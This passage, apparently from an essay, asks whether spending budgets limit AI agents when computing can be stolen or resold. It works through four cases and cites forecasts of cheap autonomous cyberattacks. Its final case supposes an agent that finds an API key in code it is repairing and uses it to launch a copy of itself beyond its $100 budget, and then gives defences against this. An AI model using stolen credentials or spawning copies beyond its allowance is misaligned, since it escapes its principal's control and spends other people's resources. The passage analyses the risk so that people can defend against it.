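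Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They wrote that many limits on the power of AI systems are and should be external to those systems, so that an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities do.

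Their argument is about AI and society in general, but it can be extended to stolen computing. More computing makes little difference when an agent lacks something else the task requires. A key to an AI service doesn't let an agent sign a lease, practise medicine or get a bank loan. Suppose an agent runs an online shop with $100 of inference and $2,000 of stock. Once the stock has sold, another $10,000 of inference brings in nothing until someone buys more stock.

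The principal usually has to pay for *R*. So the budget claim is much more likely to hold for an agent that has to buy goods or rent a workshop than for one that writes software, even if both run on stolen inference. Mining could turn stolen computing into money for goods or rent, but it would yield only about two cents for each dollar's worth of computing.

Trust is harder to steal than computing power, but people do steal it. AWS, for example, was patient with Ho because he was using a rich man's name. An intruder who hijacks a company's cloud account may also gain access to its files and internal network. This matters because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an AI system's potential to affect the world on its own depends on its capability, its autonomy and its access to some channel of influence.

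*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives some support to both sides. Carlsmith argues that even a very capable AI system would find it hard to get and keep power on a large scale, and that outperforming the best individual people is not the same as outperforming the best organisations. But he also thinks that an AI that could easily hack into computers would find it much easier to get more computing power, money and information.

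John Hultquist's November 2026 warning about "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks", which Sugue reports, also concerns hacking. The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring in hacking than in most fields, because hacking requires no stock, premises or licence, and an attacker with more agents can try more targets.

Hultquist's warning is a forecast, and he works for a company that sells security services. Reports so far describe a few campaigns that used stolen keys, not a deluge. He may also overstate the role of theft. Attackers can pay for inference out of their profits, and at $21 an hour many would earn enough to do so. Stolen computing power matters most to attackers who don't expect to earn anything, such as the hacktivist who used stolen API keys, and to those who want to avoid leaving a payment record.

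Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They list cyberwarfare among the misuses of AI that concern them, and they want defences where attackers strike because they don't think training a model to refuse is enough. Hultquist's advice to watch how AI accounts are used and to require a second check at login fits that approach. The remaining disagreement is probably over how quickly defenders will adapt. An attacker who needs six hours will have plenty of opportunities if defenders take years to secure their accounts.

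### Four cases

A hobbyist with $100 a month sees an offer of unlimited access to the best models for $60. David says it is a red flag when a premium AI deal is priced far below the provider's own. But $60 might not seem suspicious, since comparable official plans start at $100 and shops often take 40% off. The word "unlimited" is a better clue, because one agent running for half the month would use $7,600 worth of inference at list prices. A reseller who was paying for that could not stay in business.

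If the hobbyist subscribes anyway, the budget claim fails, because the hobbyist spends less than before and the agent has far more computing power. But the agent still has no premises, staff or reputation, so the result may be no more alarming than many unfinished games.

Suppose a programmer runs a private agent on their company's API key for 12 hours a night, 22 weeknights a month. That is 264 hours, worth about $5,600. If the company has 50 programmers who each run an agent for four hours every working day, they already use 4,400 hours a month. The private agent then adds 6% to the bill, and the company may not notice for a long time.

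The programmer pays nothing, so the claim fails here too, and the access is likely to last longer than the hobbyist's. The main restraint is the risk of dismissal, because the company can find out who is using the key. If the agent were doing the company's work overnight, the claim would hold, because the company would be the principal and would be paying for its own agent.

A rich firm has $10 million to spend on a model whose provider refuses to serve it. It buys access through a reseller at half price and gets $20 million worth of inference. That is technically more than its budget would buy from the provider, but the firm lacked permission rather than money. The case is therefore good evidence that firms can get around bans, but very weak evidence that they can get around budget limits.

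Someone gives an agent $100 to repair a program, and the agent finds a working API key in the code. The agent's own requests go through that person's account, so it will stop when the $100 runs out. To continue past that limit, it would have to use the stolen key to start a second copy of itself before the money ran out. The copy could then run until it reached the key's quota or the owner revoked the key.

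This possibility is inferred from how agents and keys work, and no agent has yet been documented doing it. If one did, the budget claim would fail without anyone having decided to break it, and the principal might still believe the agent could use at most $100 worth of computing.

A principal who wants to prevent this has to limit more than spending. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that an AI system can allocate resources to itself if it has access to cloud accounts and credentials, but not without that access. It advises narrowing the permissions of an agent that needs some access to do its job. In this example, the principal could remove live keys from the code before the agent starts, and block the agent from contacting AI services other than its own.
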